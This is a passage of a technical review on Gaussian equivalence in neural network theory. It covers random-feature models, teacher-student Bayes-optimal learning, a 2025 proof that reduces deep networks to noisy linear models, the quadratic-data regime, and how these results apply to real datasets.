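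The independence assumption misses the random off-diagonal entries of the first layer's empirical kernel K̂₁, which all second-layer units share. For example, with two hidden layers, λ = 1, orthogonal inputs with C_μμ = 1, and an odd σ, the infinite-width kernel is a multiple of the identity, and these entries are small, of relative size 1/√N₁. The nested recursion sets them to zero and keeps only a common scale. But there are about P² of them, and together they make tᵀK̂₁t fluctuate by a relative amount √(2/N₁).

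The next layer passes these fluctuations on, reduced by the fraction of the variance of σ(h) that comes from its linear part. That fraction is 0.96 for erf at this layer and 2/π = 0.64 for the sign function. At small loads and T = 0, the kernel's overall factor is then

1 + (α₂ + wα₁)(s₂ − 1),

where w is the square of that fraction and measures how much the first layer's width matters.

| σ | w by direct calculation | w in the nested recursion | w if all factors multiply |
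|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| erf | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1 |
| sign | 0.41 | 0 | 1 |

For erf, the product is close to the direct result, but the nested recursion is far from it. For the sign function, both are far off, and the lower layer's width matters, contrary to the 2023 solution. These results hold only for orthogonal inputs and small loads, but they are enough to rule out the nested recursion as an exact theory of deep non-linear networks.

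## Random inputs: feature models, teacher networks and what has been proved

Every calculation so far fixes the training inputs and averages over the weights. The older, random-feature version of Gaussian equivalence averages over random inputs instead. Most of the theorems are for this setting, including one from 2025 that covers networks in which every layer learns.

### Three constants for a random hidden layer

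A random-feature model trains only its readout weights, so with a squared loss, training is linear regression on the N activations.

Suppose that the inputs consist of independent standard Gaussian numbers and λ = 1, so every pre-activation hᵢ behaves nearly like a standard Gaussian variable g. The equivalence replaces the activation σ(hᵢ) with

κ₀ + κ₁hᵢ + κ* zᵢ,

where zᵢ is a standard Gaussian variable, drawn afresh for every unit and every input, and

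κ₀ = E[σ(g)], κ₁ = E[gσ(g)], κ*² = E[σ(g)²] − κ₀² − κ₁².

For ReLU, κ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and κ₁ = 0.5. The noise has variance ½ − 1/(2π) − ¼ ≈ 0.091, so κ* ≈ 0.301. For erf, κ₀ = 0, κ₁ ≈ 0.651 and κ* ≈ 0.200.

The Gaussian replacement approximates a single unit poorly. At h = −2 a ReLU unit outputs 0, whereas its replacement outputs −0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The claim is only that a model trained on many such units has the same errors as one trained on their replacements.

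The Hermite expansion explains why that is plausible. If the weight vectors of two units have correlation ρ, the covariance of their activations over random inputs is κ₁²ρ plus terms in ρ² and higher powers. The replacement keeps the linear term and drops the rest. With 784 input dimensions a typical ρ is 1/28, so for two ReLU units the linear term is about 0.009 and the quadratic one about 0.0001. The leftover parts of different activations are therefore almost uncorrelated. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) gives this explanation as a heuristic, but its main results are theorems.

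Mei and Montanari consider ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared readout weights. The inputs and weight vectors are uniform on spheres, and the number of examples P, the number of units N and the input dimension N0 grow in proportion. In this limit they prove formulas for the training and test errors, and the model with Gaussian replacements has the same test error. Simulations of the Gaussian model with ReLU's constants, 100 input dimensions and 300 examples agreed with the formula. If the penalty is small, the test error peaks where the number of units equals the number of examples, then falls again as the network widens.

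The non-linear part of the target function behaves like label noise in these formulas. The model cannot learn any of it at any width proportional to N0, so the variance of that part remains in the test error.

### From one weighted sum to the training error

Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, used the non-rigorous replica method to extend the error formulas to general convex losses. Dhifallah and Lu (2020), in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features*, analysed the Gaussian model rigorously, but relied on the conjecture that the non-linear model has the same errors.

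The first step towards a proof was a central limit theorem for one weighted sum of activations, which Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) studied in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*. For fixed weight vectors wᵢ and a Gaussian input x, the pre-activations hᵢ of the N units are jointly Gaussian with covariance wᵢ·wⱼ/N0. The sum Σᵢ vᵢσ(hᵢ) is therefore the projected activation u of the fixed-data theory, with weight vectors in place of training inputs and readout weights in place of dual variables. If both the inputs and the weights are Gaussian, the two central limit theorems are the same statement with N and P swapped. Unlike random weight vectors, however, images are not nearly orthogonal.

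This does not settle the training error. Training picks the readout weights using the same examples, and the non-linear and Gaussian models end up with different weights. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, handled this by replacing the examples one at a time. They start with non-linear activations for all P examples, switch one example to its Gaussian counterpart, retrain, switch the next, and so on. To compare two neighbouring steps, they use the readout weights obtained by training without the switched example. These weights are independent of that example, so the central limit theorem applies. Each switch shifts the training error by about N^(−3/2), up to powers of log N. Since P is proportional to N, the P switches together shift it by about N^(−1/2).

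The argument works only if the trained readout weights are spread over many units. Hu and Lu prove that they are by showing that the largest weight typically stays below a power of log N. Pacelli and colleagues assume the corresponding property of the dual variables.

The theorem covers any smooth convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, so it includes logistic regression. The labels must depend on a single direction in the input space. The activation function must be odd with three bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU, although Hu and Lu expect the result to hold for ReLU too. The result for the test error also assumes that a slightly perturbed version of the training problem has a well-behaved limit. In their simulations, with 200 input dimensions and 600 examples, the two models already had very similar errors, both in regression with ReLU and in classification with tanh.

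Some theorems under the same name concern only the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix. The latest is by Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, and covers networks with complex numbers as inputs, weights and activations. A complex activation function can respond to the pre-activation h and, separately, to its complex conjugate h̄, so the replacement becomes

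κ₀ + c₁h + c₂h̄ + noise,

and the noise may vary more along one direction of the complex plane than along another. Applying ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts gives c₁ = ½ and c₂ = 0. If σ keeps only the ReLU of the real part, then c₁ = c₂ = ¼ for rotationally symmetric pre-activations, and a formula without h̄ would be wrong. Kanazawa proves that the eigenvalue distributions agree in the proportional limit under additional assumptions, and leaves the equality of training and test errors as a conjecture. Eigenvalues alone would not be enough for most losses. As Hu and Lu point out, outside ridge regression the errors are not simple functions of the spectrum.

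### Trained hidden weights: a student and its teacher

If the first layer is trained, its weights depend on the training data and may no longer be nearly orthogonal. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, found a setting where this difficulty can be controlled. A teacher network with random Gaussian weights labels Gaussian inputs. A student with the same architecture is given everything about the teacher except its weights. It predicts by averaging over the Bayesian posterior, which achieves the lowest average test error possible on this problem.

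In this setting the teacher and a sample from the posterior are statistically interchangeable given the dataset, so averaged over teachers and datasets, a posterior sample has exactly the distribution of the prior. Physicists call this interchangeability the Nishimori property. The student's learned weights are therefore Gaussian in the same sense as the teacher's, and the conditions for the central limit theorem should hold with high probability.

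Cui and colleagues conjectured that the outputs of several posterior samples at a random new input are jointly Gaussian, for any depth. They also conjectured that no student unit becomes noticeably aligned with a particular teacher unit, because P proportional to N0 is too little data for that. The replica method then gives the optimal error in closed form. It equals the optimal error for a much simpler target,

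y = η θ·x/√N0 + √γ ξ,

where θ is a vector of N0 standard Gaussian weights and ξ is fresh noise for each example. The non-linear parts of all the layers end up in the noise.

The formulas predict that ridge regression on the raw inputs attains the optimal error when its penalty equals the noise-to-signal ratio γ/η². Kernel regression also attains it, sometimes with a negative penalty. For classification, logistic regression came within about 0.0001 of the optimal error in an example with two hidden layers. Cui and colleagues compared these predictions with networks trained by gradient descent on data from teachers with 500 inputs and 700 units per layer. Even a student with 1,500 units per layer did not achieve an error below the optimal curve, while tuned ridge regression followed the curve closely.

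### The 2025 proof

Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) proved the deep equivalence in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory. They assume that the inputs and all weights are independent standard Gaussian variables. The activation function and the function that turns the network's output into a label must both be odd, with bounded first and second derivatives. The labels include some Gaussian noise.

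The main theorem compares a network of L layers with one of L − 1 layers. The quantity that it bounds is the mutual information between the training set and the teacher's weights, per training example, which measures how much each example reveals. Up to a simple extra term, it is −(1/P) E[log Z], with the partition function Z now averaged over datasets. If D is the smallest of the input dimension and the layer widths, the two networks differ by at most a constant times

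(1 + √(P/D) + P/D) / √D.

In the proportional limit this bound vanishes like 1/√D, so halving it requires networks four times as wide. Because the constant is not explicit, the theorem gives no guarantee for a network of a particular size.

The proof builds a family of problems indexed by t between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the labels come from the full network, and at t = 1 they come from a network without its last hidden layer, plus noise. The derivative of the mutual information with respect to t splits into terms for single examples and terms for pairs of examples. The single-example terms cancel because the noise has exactly the variance of the part of σ that the linear replacement misses. The roughly P² pair terms could add up to something large, but they stay small because the activations on two different random inputs are nearly orthogonal in every layer and the leading contributions of each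 pair cancel. The proof requires σ to be odd to preserve this near-orthogonality from layer to layer.

Repeating the step removes all L layers. Let c₀ = 1, and for each layer define

c_ℓ = E[σ(√c_{ℓ−1} g)²], b_ℓ = E[σ′(√c_{ℓ−1} g)], ε_ℓ = c_ℓ − b_ℓ²c_{ℓ−1}.

Layer ℓ multiplies the linear signal by b_ℓ and adds noise of variance ε_ℓ, which the layers above then rescale. At the end the signal strength η² is the product of all b_ℓ², and the noise variance is

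γ = Σ_ℓ ε_ℓ Π_{i>ℓ} b_i².

For a fixed number of layers L, the total error of the L steps has the same order in D and P as the error of one step. Depth matters more through γ. With erf, one hidden layer turns 8.6% of the label variance into noise, two layers turn 12.4%, and five layers turn 17.8%.

The optimal error for the linear target with noise follows from a quadratic equation. With α₀ = P/N0 and negligible additional label noise, it is γ + e, where e is the positive root of

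e² + (γ + (α₀ − 1)η²)e − η²γ = 0.

The table gives this error for erf networks as a percentage of the label variance.

| hidden layers | P = N0 | P = 2N0 | P = 10N0 | limit for large P/N0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 16% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 40% | 22% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 48% | 31% | 19.7% | 17.8% |

No learning method can do better on average, not even a student with the teacher's architecture. The widths of the hidden layers do not appear in the calculation. Camilli and colleagues call this a trivialisation of deep networks, and conclude that one must study much larger training sets to escape it.

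The theorem compares the optimal errors on two datasets, one labelled by the deep teacher and the other by the linear one. Camilli and colleagues stress that it does not describe a linear model trained on the deep teacher's labels. The stronger statement that ridge regression on those labels does equally well comes from the formulas of Cui and colleagues, who say that concurrent work justifies this part of their reasoning in some settings.

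### Quadratically many examples

A network with N0 inputs and N hidden units has about N0·N weights, so a training set proportional to N0 is far too small to determine them. The bound of Camilli and colleagues still vanishes if the number of training examples P grows faster than N0 but more slowly than N0^(3/2), which is about 32,000 examples for 1,000 inputs. When N is comparable to N0, counting weights suggests that the equivalence should break down only at around N0², or a million examples. The theorem does not settle what happens between these two sizes.

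Cui and colleagues ran a small experiment in the quadratic regime, using teachers with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units (620 weights in all) and ReLU or erf activations. Once the number of examples was of order N0², a network with 30 hidden units trained with Adam learned the teacher with a squared error of about 0.00001. The best kernel method had an error about a thousand times larger, because it can learn only a quadratic approximation in this regime. Ridge regression did even worse. The proportional limit rules out this kind of feature learning for a matched teacher.

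Theory for this regime has begun to appear. Camilli and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Maillard and others for quadratic activation functions, and a 2025 framework by Barbier and others that handles any activation function and weight distribution.

For random features, the Gaussian replacement can fail even though the first layer is not trained. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of features and the number of examples both grow like N0². A linear model on quadratic features computes (xᵀBx − Tr B)/√2 for some symmetric matrix B. Like the earlier Breuer-Major sum of rank 2, this is close to Gaussian only if no single eigenvalue of B dominates. If the target is a quadratic function of the input along one direction, training gives B a large eigenvalue in that direction, and the model's output gains a chi-squared component.

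A squared loss depends only on means and covariances, so it stays the same when the variables are replaced by Gaussians with matching means and covariances. Other losses can change. For example, g² − 1 is positive with probability 32%, whereas a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive with probability 50%, so a Gaussian model gives the wrong probability of a positive sign.

Wen and colleagues tested this with 50 input dimensions, 1,250 examples and ReLU features. One target was a polynomial in a single direction of the input, and the other was a polynomial of the same degree with random coefficients. The Gaussian model makes identical predictions for the two. They trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss, a standard classification loss, and measured either the squared error or the share of examples misclassified. The Gaussian prediction was right in all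 four combinations for the random polynomial, but only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared for the single-direction target.

Their corrected model keeps the chi-squared component along the target's direction and replaces everything else with Gaussian variables. They prove that this model gives the correct training and test errors in the quadratic regime for a large class of losses and targets. Their simulations agree with it where the purely Gaussian model fails.

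### From random inputs to a given dataset

These theorems differ from the fixed-data theory because they assume a particular kind of random input, not because they average over the inputs. Mei and Montanari show that the test error hardly varies from one random dataset to another, and Camilli and colleagues prove that the variance of (1/P) log Z is at most a constant times 1/P + 1/D. Almost every dataset that fits the assumptions therefore gives nearly the same result, but a set of photographs does not fit them.

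The theorems treat the non-linear part of a unit's activation, which remains after subtracting the mean and the linear part, as independent noise for each example. When inputs are nearly orthogonal, the correlation between these non-linear parts is close to zero. For two inputs with correlation 0.5, which is realistic for uncentred images, it is 0.22 over random weights for a ReLU unit and 0.10 for erf. The non-linear parts are then partly shared between examples, so a non-linear model can learn from them, and the theorems no longer justify replacing it with a linear model.

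Gaussian inputs are not strictly necessary. *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2025) analyses deep networks with random hidden weights on inputs from a broader class of distributions. It proves that rounding every hidden weight to one of two values does not increase the test error. The inputs must still have a covariance matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues are of the same order. Real images violate this condition because their variance is concentrated in a few directions.

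The labels also differ. When they come from a one-hidden-layer teacher with the student's prior, the label-kernel score s averages 1, so the effective action predicts no effect of width, as in the theorem of Camilli and colleagues. This agreement tests the fixed-data theory only at s = 1, the one point where its correction vanishes, so the infinite-width theory passes the test equally well. For labels that do not come from the prior, such as those of CIFAR-10, whose score rises steadily, the Nishimori property is not available either, and no theorem here controls the learned weights.

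Numerical evidence for Gaussian equivalence extends beyond the cases that have been proved. Wen and colleagues cite extensive numerical studies in which Gaussian surrogates accurately predicted errors for real data and for features taken from trained networks. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) lists equivalence for trained features as a conjecture. Such a surrogate can take its covariance from the data instead of from the constants κ₀, κ₁ and κ*, so it can be accurate where the reduction to a noisy linear model fails. However, it still describes only the training of the last layer, while the effective action has to account for all layers.
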